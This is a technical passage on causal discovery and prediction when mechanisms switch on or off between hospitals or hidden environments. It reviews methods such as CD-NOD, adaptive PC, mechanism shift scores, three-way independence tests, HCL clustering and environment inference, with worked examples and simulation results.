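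If $E$ has edges to both ends of a link, the collider rule no longer applies. CD-NOD then relies on the principle that a cause's distribution and the mechanism of its effect change independently. Suppose $Y$ causes $Z$ through $Z = bY + \varepsilon$, where $Y$ has variance $v$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. In the causal direction, the changing quantities are $v$ and $b$, which are assumed to change independently. In the reverse direction, they are the variance of $Z$, $b^2v + 1$, and the slope for predicting $Y$ from $Z$, $bv/(b^2v+1)$. Both depend on $v$ and $b$, so their changes are generally related. CD-NOD measures the dependence between the changes in each direction and chooses the direction with the weaker dependence.

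CD-NOD allows hidden common causes only if they are constant within each environment. This excludes the department at Mount Sinai, which varied from patient to patient. CD-NOD also detects that a mechanism changed but, as Rabel and Runge point out, not whether the change is qualitative. A coefficient that goes from 1 to 2 gives the same graph as one that goes from 1 to 0, where the mechanism switches off.

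### Choosing the data test by test

Günther and colleagues combine the two strategies in an adaptive version of PC. It produces one graph for each value $r$ of the context variable $R$:

1. Join every pair of variables, including $R$.
2. For each pair, go through the possible conditioning sets among their current neighbours, starting with the smallest.
3. If the conditioning set contains $R$, run the test only on records with $R = r$. Otherwise run it on all the records.
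4. Delete the edge at the first independence.
5. Add arrowheads as in ordinary PC, then repeat the search for the next value of $R$.

To extend the bedside-scanning example, suppose flu admissions $F$ and staff absences $A$ together determine whether bedside scanning is on ($R = 1$). When it is on, more flu admissions mean more portable X-rays, $P$. When it is off, there are few portable X-rays, and their number does not depend on flu admissions. The arrows are $F \to R \leftarrow A$ and $R \to P$, plus $F \to P$ only when $R = 1$.

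The first test of $F$ and $A$ has an empty conditioning set, so it uses every day's data. It finds them independent, so their edge is deleted. They are dependent among the bedside-scanning days, but finding this dependence later would not restore the edge.

For $F$ and $P$, the test with an empty conditioning set finds a dependence. The test given $R$ uses one kind of day at a time. Among days without bedside scanning it finds independence and deletes the edge, while among days with it the edge survives. To separate $A$ from $P$ on bedside-scanning days, the algorithm must condition on both $R$ and $F$, because selection has linked absences to flu there. The three strategies would find these edges, given perfect tests:

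| Strategy | Bedside scanning on | Bedside scanning off |
|---|---|---|
| Separate searches | $F - P$, and falsely $F - A$ | Falsely $F - A$ |
| Pooled search | $F - R$, $A - R$, $R - P$, $F - P$ | The same four |
| Adaptive search | $F - R$, $A - R$, $R - P$, $F - P$ | $F - R$, $A - R$, $R - P$ |

Separate searches miss every link to $R$ because it is constant within each group of days.

The rule works more generally because the two difficulties arise in different parts of the graph. Under the method's assumptions, a mechanism can switch off only if $R$ is one of its inputs. The direct causes of the affected variable therefore include $R$, and so does the conditioning set that removes the edge. Selection creates false edges among the causes of $R$, and conditioning sets without $R$ can remove those edges. If the graph has no cycle through $R$, a variable can't be both a cause and an effect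 of $R$.

#### Assumptions and simulations

Günther and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct skeleton for every context, assuming perfect tests and a version of faithfulness. The analyst must also observe $R$, which can take only a finite number of values, and there must be no hidden common causes. The descriptive and physical graphs must coincide, so that a missing edge means a changed mechanism and not just a narrow range of data. Arrows may reverse between contexts, but the combined graph can't contain longer cycles or any cycle through $R$ or its causes.

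They tested it on random linear models with eight variables, one of which served as the context, and an edge density of 0.4. The nonzero coefficients were ±1.2, ±1.5 or ±1.8, so no link was weak. They made the context variable categorical by splitting it at quantiles, and in the main experiment they removed links in particular contexts. They repeated each setting up to 100 times, sometimes fewer because the procedure for generating graphs could fail.

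The adaptive search produced fewer false edges than separate searches. When the researchers supplied the links from the context to its effects, the adaptive search did best overall, slightly ahead of a method that keeps only the edges found by both separate and pooled searches. When they supplied all the context's links, separate searches found the most true edges, but also more false ones. On union graphs, the adaptive search slightly outperformed CD-NOD. A version of joint causal inference that allows for hidden common causes found fewer edges, both true and false.

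When the context's links had to be found from the data, false edges became much more common and the adaptive search had trouble beating pooled search. This is partly because a wrong decision about $R$ affects later tests. If the algorithm mistakenly deletes the edge between $R$ and $P$, it may never condition on $R$ when testing $P$, and the search then reverts to pooled data without warning. Günther and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the independence test, which assumed a particular form for the relation between $R$ and the other variables. In a smaller experiment, a more flexible test reduced the false edges but took more computation.

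For hospital data, this suggests using what staff know about why a routine starts and what it directly affects. That knowledge may be easier to get than a reliable test.

### Fitting one graph with interactions

Pooled data can also reveal differences between environments if the fitted model contains interaction terms. Watson and colleagues estimate heterogeneous causal graphs this way. Their algorithm, interactive structural learning, fits one coefficient matrix $B$ to everyone's data.

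It begins with a graph search under two kinds of constraint. The model's assumptions rule out some arrows from the start, such as any arrow from a mediator to the treatment. The graph must also have no cycles, which for $m$ nodes means

$$\mathrm{tr}\big[(I + t\,B \odot B)^m\big] - m = 0.$$

Here $B \odot B$ contains the squared coefficients, $I$ is the identity matrix, $t$ is a positive constant, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Multiplying the matrix by itself traces routes along the arrows, and any route that returns to its starting point adds a positive amount to the diagonal. Squaring the coefficients prevents positive and negative ones from cancelling. The search looks for a matrix that fits the data well, with penalties for violating either constraint.

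The algorithm next deletes all coefficients smaller than a chosen threshold. Watson and colleagues recommend picking the threshold at which data generated from the estimated graph best match the real data. The algorithm then refits the remaining coefficients by regressing each variable on its estimated parents using LASSO, which penalises large coefficients. This reduces the bias left over from the search.

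To compute confidence intervals, the algorithm repeats the whole procedure on many bootstrap samples, which are sets of records drawn at random with replacement from the original data. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. Thresholding can make every estimate the same, which shrinks the interval to a single point. For example, an edge that narrowly misses the threshold every time would appear to have an effect of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

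#### Simulations

The usual measure of error here is the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one would have to add, delete or reverse to obtain the true graph. Watson and colleagues generated 100 datasets for each kind of graph, with these average results:

| Simulated graph | Nodes | Records | Structural Hamming distance | Share of true edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No active mediators | 12 | 500 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
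| Parallel mediators | 12 | 500 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Sequential mediators | 12 | 500 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 38 mediators | 44 | 1,000 | 14.67 | 0.90 |
| 18 baseline variables | 44 | 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 10 mediators, 22 baseline variables | 56 | 1,000 | 2.39 | 0.99 |

With 1,000 records, the average error for each of the 12-node graphs was at most 0.01. Watson and colleagues convert the 14.67 errors in the hardest case, out of 968 possible, to an accuracy of 98.5%. This measure is flattering because most possible edges are absent from a sparse graph, so even a graph with no edges would score well. The share of true edges that the algorithm missed, 10%, is more informative.

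The simulations also favoured the algorithm in other ways. Every coefficient was −1, 0 or 1, so every real edge was far above the threshold of 0.4 in absolute value. All the noise was normally distributed with the same variance, a special case in which the data determine the direction of every arrow. The algorithm outperformed NOTEARS, an earlier search method for linear graphs, but some of that advantage may come from the algorithm's built-in constraints on which arrows are possible.

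The algorithm could also miss a switch because it applies its threshold to each term separately. If a spurious mechanism has a coefficient of 1 in one hospital and an interaction of −1 switches it off in another, both terms easily pass the threshold. But their estimates might be 0.98 and −0.95, which leaves 0.03 in the second hospital instead of zero. The analyst would need a separate threshold or a confidence interval for the sum.

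#### The trauma survivors

Watson and colleagues took their data on insomnia and later post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) from AURORA, a large study that recruits people after a traumatic experience and follows their recovery. The possible mediators were early symptoms of PTSD, stress, acute distress and depression, measured two weeks after the trauma. The moderators included age, gender, race, education, earlier health and childhood trauma.

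Chronic stress strengthened the estimated effect of insomnia on all four early conditions, and education weakened it. Gender changed the effect on early stress but not on the other three. Early stress and early PTSD symptoms mediated most of insomnia's effect on later PTSD.

Watson and colleagues suggest that preventive treatment aimed at these two conditions is more likely to help men, the only group with even marginally significant effects. The interaction between insomnia and gender is more direct evidence of a difference, but it was also only marginally significant for later PTSD. Nobody knows the true graph for these patients, so the application shows what the method produces but doesn't test whether it is right.

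### Counting the mechanisms that change

Perry and colleagues use differences between environments to choose among the graphs that PC can't tell apart. Their mechanism shift score counts how many mechanisms would have to change if a candidate graph $G$ were true, and it prefers the graph with the lowest count:

$$\mathrm{MSS}(G) = \sum_j \sum_{e < e'} \mathbb{1}\big[P^e(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j^G) \neq P^{e'}(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j^G)\big].$$

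The sums run over all variables and all pairs of environments, and $\mathrm{PA}_j^G$ are the parents of $X_j$ in the candidate graph.

In the running example with one spurious feature, the skeleton is $C - Y - Z$, and three graphs fit its independences. Suppose the feature is active in hospital A and inactive in hospital B:

| Graph | Changes if only the switch differs | Changes if average exposure also differs |
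|---|---|---|
| $C \to Y \to Z$ (true) | 1 | 2 |
| $C \leftarrow Y \to Z$ | 1 | 3 |
| $C \leftarrow Y \leftarrow Z$ | 2 | 3 |

Flipping the switch alone is enough to show that $Z$ is an effect of severity. It does not show whether exposure causes severity or severity causes exposure, because neither variable's mechanism changes. If the hospitals also differ in exposure, the true graph has the lowest score.

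Comparing environments in pairs helps when there are many of them. Suppose a third hospital treats the infection differently, which changes how exposure leads to severity. Each of the three mechanisms now differs between at least two hospitals, so a pooled search joins the environment to every variable and the collider rule can no longer orient any edge. Comparing only hospitals A and B still favours the true graph. Adding the third hospital can't reverse this, because the true graph never has more changes than a rival in any pair, as Perry and colleagues prove.

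They also work out how many environments are enough. If each mechanism differs between two environments with the same probability $\rho$, and $N$ graphs fit the independences, the score singles out the true graph from $n$ environments with a probability of at least

$$1 - N\big(1 - \rho(1-\rho)\big)^{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}.$$

With three graphs and $\rho = 1/2$, the formula gives a guarantee of 83% for 20 environments. With $\rho = 0.1$, it gives no guarantee for 20 environments and one of about 55% for 40. The hospitals must differ often enough to be informative, but not in every mechanism at once.

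In simulations with six variables and perfect tests, the score recovered the whole graph given enough environments, while pooled PC found only the equivalence class. With real tests, the results depended heavily on the test, and one that assumed linear relations did noticeably worse on nonlinear data. Perry and colleagues also applied the score to measurements of 11 proteins under nine experimental conditions. They took the skeleton from the accepted network and used the score only to choose the directions of the arrows, most of which matched that network.

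Like CD-NOD, the score does not distinguish a weakened mechanism from an absent one. It also assumes that any hidden common cause is constant within each environment.

### Recent work and the limits of labels

A newer result needs far fewer environments. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) proves that data from two extra environments can determine a graph of any size, even with nonlinear mechanisms. However, the functions that connect the variables must stay the same, and only the noise may change. In the running example, a switch changes a function but not the noise, so the theorem doesn't cover spurious mechanisms that turn on and off.

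Applied researchers still have to choose between one graph and several. In *Causal Intelligence for Constraint-Aware Intervention Design to Induce State Transitions*, Song, Mueller and Manatakis (2026) present COAST, a method of searching for interventions that move cells from one state to another, such as from diseased to healthy. It keeps the data from the two states separate and can estimate either a shared graph or one for each state.

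In three tests on melanoma cells, COAST correctly identified the gene that experimenters had disabled. But those tests used a single graph of 36 genes and a model fitted to 5,039 unaltered cells, and two of the altered groups had only 170 and 164 cells. The simulated benchmarks also gave both states the same underlying graph, apart from the interventions. The results therefore support the search for interventions more than the estimation of a separate graph for each state.

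Labels don't show why two environments differ. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a review of the field, stresses that a model must specify what changes between environments and what they share. If nobody knows which mechanisms changed, further assumptions are needed to tell a changed mechanism from a change in selection or in hidden common causes.

Joint causal inference and CD-NOD assume that selection hasn't affected which cases enter the data. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (2026) instead includes selection in the model, and considers data from several populations, such as moths in Manchester during and after the Industrial Revolution. Comparing populations lets its algorithm orient more arrows and rule out some variables as targets of selection, but even with several populations, the data can't confirm that selection took place. An analyst with labelled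 hospital records has the same problem if a spurious association might come from how each hospital decides whom to scan.

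## Estimating the graphs when environments are hidden

A hospital may start and stop a routine many times over ten years without anyone noting the dates. Its records then mix two environments, and an analyst has to work out which records come from the same environment and which edges differ between the two causal graphs.

Suppose a yes-or-no feature matches the diagnosis for 80% of patients while the routine runs and for 50% while it doesn't, which is no better than chance. If the routine runs half the time, the feature matches the diagnosis in 65% of all records. A weaker routine that runs all the time and produces a 65% match would give the same table of feature against diagnosis. Only further information can distinguish these cases, such as the order of the records or other features that switch at the same time.

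### Grouping first

Most methods look for groups in the data and then estimate a graph for each group. The simplest cut a time series into windows and estimate a graph for each window, or cluster the records by similarity. Others alternate between the two steps. *Beyond Stationarity in Time Series* (Zan, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that alternates between dividing a series into regimes and estimating a graph within each. Regime-PCMCI, an earlier method, fits a predictive model to each regime and then reassigns the time points so that the models predict them as well as possible. Varambally, Ma and Yu (2023), in *Discovering Mixtures of Structural Causal Models from Time Series Data*, jointly estimate the causal models and the probability that each sample belongs to each model.

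Rabel and Runge object to methods that group records before testing for independence, because more data make the tests more sensitive to records in the wrong group. In the running example with one spurious feature, suppose that 5% of the records in the "off" group come from periods when the mechanism was on. Severity and the feature then have a correlation of about 0.07 in that group, where it should be zero. A test on 200 records would detect this correlation about one time in six, but a test on 5,000 would nearly always detect it, and the method would report an edge that isn't there. To prevent this, the share of misplaced records has to shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records, so it must at least halve when the amount of data quadruples.

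That is plausible if the hospital changed its routine only twice. But if the routine keeps changing, every extra year of records adds more switching dates to find, while the graph gets no more complex.

### Testing for a change directly

Rabel and Runge therefore leave out the grouping. They keep an ordinary search algorithm such as PC but give it an independence test with three possible answers: two variables are independent throughout, dependent throughout, or dependent in some periods and independent in others. The test works as follows:

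1. Cut the records into consecutive blocks and compute the correlation in each block (or the partial correlation, if the test conditions on other variables).
2. Check whether the correlations vary more between blocks than chance allows.
3. If they don't, run an ordinary independence test and answer "independent" or "dependent".
4. If they do, check whether the weaker correlations centre on zero. If so, answer "changes". Otherwise answer "dependent", because the link only varies in strength.

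Step 2 counts the blocks with unusually low correlations. If the link had a constant strength, about 10 blocks in 100 would fall below the tenth percentile expected for that strength, and 30 would be almost impossible. Step 4 averages the correlations below a cutoff and corrects for the cutoff also removing some of the higher values from the "off" periods. No step requires deciding whether a particular block was on or off.

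Checking for variation first helps detect links that change sign. If a link is positive half the time and equally negative the other half, the overall correlation is close to zero, so an ordinary test can easily miss the link.

Longer blocks give less noisy correlations, but a larger share of them contain records from both before and after a switch. If a routine typically lasts 200 records and each block holds 50, about one block in four is mixed in this way.

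The algorithm first runs the search with the test result "changes" treated as "dependent", which gives the union graph, and records every test that returned "changes". It then works out which combinations of settings occur in the data and repeats the search for each one. It can reuse the earlier test results, so it usually finishes after two rounds.

One switch can change the results of several tests. In the running example, switching off the arrow from severity to $Z$ also removes the association between exposure and $Z$. The algorithm doesn't count this as a second switch, because exposure and $Z$ are independent given severity in every period. It places the switch between severity and $Z$, because no conditioning set makes them independent while the mechanism is on.

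The method assumes that the settings follow a certain kind of pattern, usually that each setting persists for a while or covers neighbouring places on a map. It also assumes that mechanisms switch independently, that all combinations of settings occur, and that the graph has no cycles. Within each combination, any independence between variables must reflect a missing arrow. The current version uses correlations, so it suits linear relationships.

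### Limits on what any method can detect

Rabel and Runge prove that if the order of the records carries no information, no method can in general determine from the data whether a link switches or stays constant. The feature that matches the diagnosis 65% of the time is a simple example.

The other result holds even when the settings persist. Reporting a switch requires concluding that the link is exactly zero in some periods, and no finite dataset can distinguish zero from a tiny nonzero value. If a test must wrongly report a switch for fewer than 5% of always-present links, however weak those links are, then under mild conditions it can't detect any kind of real switch more than 5% of the time. Rabel and Runge instead control errors on average over a plausible range of cases. They prove that, in this average sense, their test converges to the right answer as the data grow, provided the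 typical period also gets longer, however slowly.

The distinction often doesn't matter for prediction, because a spurious mechanism with a coefficient of 0.01 is about as useless as one that is off.

### Simulated comparisons

Rabel and Runge compared four methods on simulated linear time series with no hidden common causes. They used the F1 score to measure how well each method found the changing links. This score combines the share of reported changes that are real with the share of real changes that the method reports.

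| Method | Information given in advance | Effect of more data on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Regime-PCMCI | The true number of regimes and a limit on the number of switches | Falls |
| Clustering, then a search in each cluster | The true number of clusters | Falls |
| Sliding windows | The cutoffs that turned out to score best | Rises slowly and levels off lower |
| Three-way test | Neither the number of regimes nor the number of switches | Rises |

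The falling scores are consistent with the objection to grouping first, but they depend on how the simulation sets the length of the periods. Rabel and Runge drew these lengths from a wide range of scales, so longer series generally contained more switches to locate. Clustering and Regime-PCMCI could do quite well on short series, and the three-way test needed roughly 1,000 data points to show its advantages.

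Regime-PCMCI also struggled when links switched independently, and failed completely with about three such links. Methods that consider the whole graph at once can gain more when many links switch together, because each link then gives evidence about the same dates. The three-way test does not use this shared timing.

On time series, its estimate of the union graph unexpectedly got worse with more data, as did the clustering method's. Rabel and Runge recommend running an ordinary search alongside it as a check. The problem didn't appear with independent records, which are more like a table of patients. But with 5,000 of these records, the slowest tenth of the runs on some larger graphs took nearly 100 times as long as the median run, or longer. All the tests used simulated data, so we still don't know how well real routines fit the assumption of persistence.

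### Clustering by causal structure

If the records have no dates or other useful order, a method has to rely on relations among the variables. *Interpretable Clustering with Adaptive Heterogeneous Causal Structure Learning in Mixed Observational Data* (Li, Zhang and Wang, 2025) proposes such a method, called HCL. HCL first fits one graph, the "backbone", to all the records. It then computes how far each variable in each record is from the value the backbone predicts, and clusters the records by these residuals.

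Next it fits a separate graph to each cluster. With $B^k$ for the coefficients in cluster $k$ and $G$ for the backbone, it minimises

$$L(B^k) + \lambda_1 \sum_{ij \in G} |B^k_{ij}| + \lambda_2 \sum_{ij \notin G} |B^k_{ij}|, \qquad \lambda_1 < \lambda_2,$$

where $L$ measures how badly the graph fits the cluster's records. The larger penalty $\lambda_2$ makes it harder for a cluster to have an edge that the backbone lacks. HCL merges clusters whose graphs are similar, updates the backbone, and repeats until no new graphs appear. This way it also chooses the number of clusters. (The values listed for the experiments, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, reverse the inequality. They may be a misprint.)

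#### What identifies the clusters

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of the observed variables can't by itself identify the causal structures, but argue that the residuals can. The second claim is hard to accept because HCL computes the residuals from those same variables, so two processes that produce identical data also produce identical residuals. Any extra ability to tell the processes apart has to come from assumptions, such as linear effects and normally distributed noise.

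According to a further result, every record ends up in the right cluster given enough data. This result assumes that the true graphs differ and that the graph fitted to a cluster made up mainly of one group's records converges to that group's true graph. The second assumption already includes much of what the method is supposed to achieve.

In the running example, no method could sort every record correctly. Suppose one spurious mechanism is on for half the patients, in no particular order. An analyst who knew both versions of the mechanism exactly, and assigned each patient to the likelier one, would still misclassify 30% of them. The record of a patient of average severity, for instance, doesn't indicate whether the mechanism was on. Among the patients assigned to the "off" group, severity and the feature would have a correlation of about −0.25. The sorting itself creates this correlation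 by picking out patients whose feature doesn't match their severity, so more data wouldn't remove it. If ten features switched together, the analyst would misclassify only 13% of patients.

#### Results

The simulations of HCL are consistent with this. Li and colleagues measured the clustering with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect groups and about 0 for random ones. With two groups of 500 records each, the index was 0.689 for graphs with 10 variables and 5 edges and 0.984 for graphs with 20 variables and 100 edges. Denser graphs give each record more relations that can indicate its group.

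| Simulated data | Adjusted Rand index | Share of true edges found | Share of reported edges that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 groups of 200 records | 0.774 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.09 and 0.10 |
| 2 groups of 500 records | 0.795 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 groups of 500 records | 0.904 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

All the graphs in this table had 10 variables and 10 edges. Standard clustering methods scored below 0.14 on the datasets with two groups, although Li and colleagues gave these methods the number of groups. HCL scored above 0.79 even when one group had 50 records and the other had 500. When all the records came from a single graph, it correctly found one group.

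An index of 0.795 for two equal groups means that roughly one record in twenty is in the wrong group, yet HCL recovered both graphs perfectly. The experiments used at most 500 records per group, so they can't show whether the graphs would get worse with more data. Each group's graph was also drawn at random, so the groups differed in many edges at once. Two hospitals that differ in a single routine would be much harder to separate. HCL was compared only with general clustering methods, not with other methods designed for mixtures of causal models.

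HCL did well on real data with known groups. Li and colleagues combined measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells that had received one of three drug treatments, and hid the treatment labels. HCL found three groups, with an index of 0.903, while the best alternative found 38, with an index of 0.496. HCL's graphs also reflected some known drug effects, such as weaker activity of the protein MEK under a drug that blocks it, but these effects test only a few parts of the graphs.

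### Mixtures of causal graphs

Another option is to analyze all the records together, without sorting them by environment. Saeed, Panigrahi and Uhler (2020), in *Causal Structure Discovery from Distributions Arising from Mixtures of DAGs*, treat the missing environment label as a hidden common cause of every variable whose mechanism differs between environments. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without cycles.) They apply FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes and marks them with two-headed edges.

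Suppose again that $Z_1$ is active only in hospital 1 and $Z_2$ only in hospital 2. PC would draw a false edge between the two features, as in the pooled search without a column for the environment. FCI can draw $Z_1 \leftrightarrow Z_2$ instead. Saeed and colleagues prove that a bidirected edge in the true union graph joins two variables whose mechanisms both vary.

The result requires the graphs of the different groups to have compatible orderings, which rules out, for example, an arrow that reverses between groups. It also identifies only some of the switches. If $Z_1$ is the only feature with a switch, the hidden label affects no other variable, so no two-headed edge appears. The graph then shows an ordinary arrow from severity to $Z_1$, as it would if the mechanism were always on. FCI also cannot, in general, recover the separate graph of each group.

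Saeed and colleagues tried this on the activity of 10 genes in two groups of ovarian cancer patients (93 and 168 people) with different survival rates. When run without the group labels, FCI gave the most two-headed edges to BIRC3, a gene that earlier research had linked to the disease. This is encouraging, but a result for one well-known gene is only weak evidence that the whole graph is right.

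When the mechanisms of two variables both vary, independence tests on mixed records can't show whether an arrow joins them. An experiment that sets one of the variables stops its mechanism from varying. *Interventional Causal Discovery in a Mixture of DAGs* (2024) proves that this makes it possible to test for an arrow from that variable to the other, unless an indirect path through other varying mechanisms also connects them.

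Most of these methods have one hidden label for the whole graph. In *Causal Mixture Models*, Mameche, Kalofolias and Vreeken (2025) allow several, each affecting a different set of variables. This better fits a hospital that changes its routines separately. Their method estimates the graph, the number of hidden labels and the group assignments together. They also report that mixed data can make it easier to tell causes from effects, much as known differences between hospitals do.

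### Spurious mechanisms that look stable

Without environment labels, a method can mistake an intermittent link for a permanent one. *Mask2Cause* (2026) tests this with a method that scores possible causal links in time series. One link operated only in the second half of each series, yet its score was 82–95% of the average for links that operated throughout. The paper treats this error as safe for screening, because the output still contains all the true links. It is less safe for someone choosing features for a predictor, because the output doesn't show that the link can disappear.

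Hidden environments are a bigger problem for invariance methods, because these methods rely on detecting changes in an association. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with an outcome and two yes-or-no features. The first feature causes the outcome and matches it 75% of the time. The second is spurious and matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When data from the two environments are pooled equally without environment labels, the spurious feature matches the outcome 85% of the time, so it looks like the better of two stable predictors.

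The same data could come from the opposite arrangement. The second feature could be the cause, matching the outcome 85% of the time in both environments, and the first could be spurious, matching it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The joint distribution of all three variables is identical in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove that, in general, the features and outcomes alone aren't enough to determine which features are invariant.

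Some methods nevertheless infer the environments. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) sorts the training examples into groups between which the spurious features differ as much as possible, and then looks for a predictor that works in both. To find such groups, it starts from a predictor trained on the pooled data and assumes that this predictor relies mainly on spurious features. Lin and colleagues tested the assumption with two sets of coloured digits. In one the colour was spurious, as in the original test of IRM, and in the other the shape of the digit was. They reversed the spurious association at test, with these accuracies:

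| Method | Environment labels | Colour spurious | Shape spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Inferred environments | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Inferring the environments worked as well as having the environment labels when the method's assumption held, but otherwise the method discarded the cause and kept the spurious feature. IRM, which used the labels, found the right feature in both cases. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) reports a similar failure for data such as molecules. Two methods that infer environments did worse than pooled training when a spurious association was, on average, as strong as the causal one.

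Having some labels isn't always enough either. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) gives an example in which each labelled environment mixes two finer ones, and a spurious feature appears invariant until someone separates them. The same problem would arise with two hospitals that both run a routine by day and stop it at night, if they admit the same share of patients by day. The spurious feature would have the same diluted association with severity in both hospitals, so comparing them wouldn't show that it is spurious.

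To address this, Lin and colleagues divide the records into environments using only extra information about each record, such as its date or location. Their method looks for the division that most exposes the predictor's reliance on unstable features, while the predictor learns to do without those features. But the extra information has to track the switch. In the two hospitals, the time of day would reveal the routine, but the date of admission would be useless.

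## How fixed predictors fare when the active set changes

A hospital's prediction system usually has fixed weights. Its developers chose the weights using data from the training hospitals, and the weights stay the same whatever routines the new hospital follows. The running example is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much worse this makes the predictions.

### Errors with one spurious feature

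Consider a predictor $aC + bZ$ in a hospital where $Y = C + \varepsilon_Y$ and $Z = sY + \varepsilon_Z$. Its error on one patient is

$$Y - aC - bZ = (1 - a - bs)\,C + (1 - bs)\,\varepsilon_Y - b\,\varepsilon_Z.$$

$C$ and the two noise terms are independent and have variance 1, so the mean squared error is

$$(1 - a - bs)^2 + (1 - bs)^2 + b^2.$$

Training only where the mechanism is active gives $a = b = 1/2$. If half the training records come from hospitals where it is active and half from hospitals where it is not, the pooled data have $E[CZ] = 1/2$, $E[Z^2] = 2$ and $E[ZY] = 1$. The pooled weights solve $a + b/2 = 1$ and $a/2 + 2b = 1$, which gives $a = 6/7$ and $b = 2/7$.

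| Predictor | Active ($s = 1$) | Inactive ($s = 0$) | Reversed ($s = -1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(C + Z)/2$, trained with $Z$ always active | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| $(6C + 2Z)/7$, trained on equal amounts of both | 0.61 | 1.10 | 1.92 |

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) names the two losses in this table. A predictor that ignores $Z$ suffers information loss, and one that relies on $Z$ suffers transfer loss when the relation changes. The information loss of $C$ alone and the transfer loss of $(C + Z)/2$ are both 0.5, so $(C + Z)/2$ has a lower average error than $C$ alone if the mechanism is active in more than half of the hospitals that use the predictor. For the pooled predictor, the threshold is only about 21%. Transfer loss can be much larger in the paper's setting, where people change their features to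 get a better decision, because a spurious feature may be easy to change.

Reversing the association is a much harsher test than removing it. The error of $(C + Z)/2$ exceeds that of $C$ alone by 2.5 under reversal and by 0.5 when the mechanism is inactive.

A mechanism that only weakens may do no damage. $(C + Z)/2$ still beats $C$ as long as $s$ stays above about 0.38. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make the same general point in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a spurious predictor. In their simulation, a predictor that used all the features beat a causal one when nothing changed and lost when the sign of the spurious relation flipped. But they put the non-causal features into the equation for the outcome, so flipping the sign also changed the outcome's mechanism, which the usual argument for causal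 predictors assumes stays the same.

### A mechanism seen on and off

If the mechanism is active in some training hospitals and inactive in others, comparing the hospitals can reveal that $Z$ is unreliable. An invariance method that succeeds then uses $C$ alone and has an error of 1 in every hospital.

Pooled training keeps $Z$, with a weight that depends on the share $p$ of training records for which the mechanism is active:

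$$b = \frac{p}{1 + 2p - p^2}$$

At $p = 0.9$ the weight is 0.45, and the error in a hospital without the mechanism is 1.37. At $p = 0.1$ the weight is 0.08 and the error is 1.01. A few records from hospitals without the routine therefore give little protection.

Pooled training may still be the better choice on average. If new hospitals have the mechanism half the time, as in the training data, the pooled predictor's average error is 0.86, compared with 1 for $C$. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, study nearly the same model, with a random coefficient in place of the switch. They prove that when the coefficients average zero, pooling never has a lower average error in new environments than the invariant predictor, because the weight on $Z$ reflects only which coefficients happened to appear in training. When the average isn't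 zero, the invariant predictor is guaranteed a lower average error only if the coefficients vary enough. An on-off switch falls under the second case, because a mix of zeros and ones can't average zero. Here, dropping $Z$ protects against larger errors in hospitals without the mechanism but raises the average error.

### A mechanism that was always on

If every training hospital follows the routine, the predictor $(C + Z)/2$ has an error of 0.5 in all of them, and the developers would measure the same error if they held out each hospital in turn as a test. The error is 1.5 in the first hospital without the routine.

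Comparing the training hospitals can't reveal the danger, because a quite different model fits their data equally well:

$$Z = C + \varepsilon', \qquad Y = \tfrac{1}{2}(C + Z) + \varepsilon''$$

Here $\varepsilon'$ has variance 2 and $\varepsilon''$ has variance 1/2. This model gives $C$, $Y$ and $Z$ the same joint distribution as the running example with $s = 1$, even if exposure differs between hospitals. But in this model $Z$ is a cause of $Y$, so leaving it out would be a mistake. In the terms of *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, descendant activation fails. If exposure differed between hospitals, invariant causal prediction would report only $C$ under either model, so an analyst would need outside knowledge to choose between them, such as whether doctors order the scan because a patient is already very ill.

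Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, describe the same limit using a measure of how much environments differ. It is roughly the largest difference between environments in the average of a spurious feature, among cases with the same causal features. In the running example, it is 1 if the switch differs between training hospitals and 0 if it doesn't. At 0, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. A value of 1 doesn't guarantee that they can be identified, because the measure reflects only the feature that changes most. It would be 1 even if one switch varied and nine others were always on. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require the environments to expose every spurious direction.

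Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method could do in a linear model when a new environment shifts the features in directions that no training environment did. Many causal models fit the training data, and the aim is to keep the error low under the worst of them. The lowest achievable error levels off as shifts in familiar directions grow, but keeps rising with shifts in new ones. The best predictor ignores the new directions if the shifts in them are large, and uses them in part if the shifts are small. Because the shifts are added to the features and don't change the coefficients, the theorem doesn't strictly cover mechanisms that switch on or off.

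Kostin and colleagues also tested this on gene activity in single cells. They trained each predictor on unaltered cells and cells in which experimenters had disabled one particular gene. Existing robust methods did best when the test cells had the same gene disabled. As the share of cells with a different disabled gene grew, these methods fell further behind a predictor designed for unfamiliar shifts.

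### A mechanism that was always off

The opposite change is usually harmless. If $Z$ varied as pure noise in training, its weight is close to zero, and the predictor relies almost entirely on $C$. When the mechanism switches on, the error stays at about 1, although a predictor that used $Z$ could have reached 0.5.

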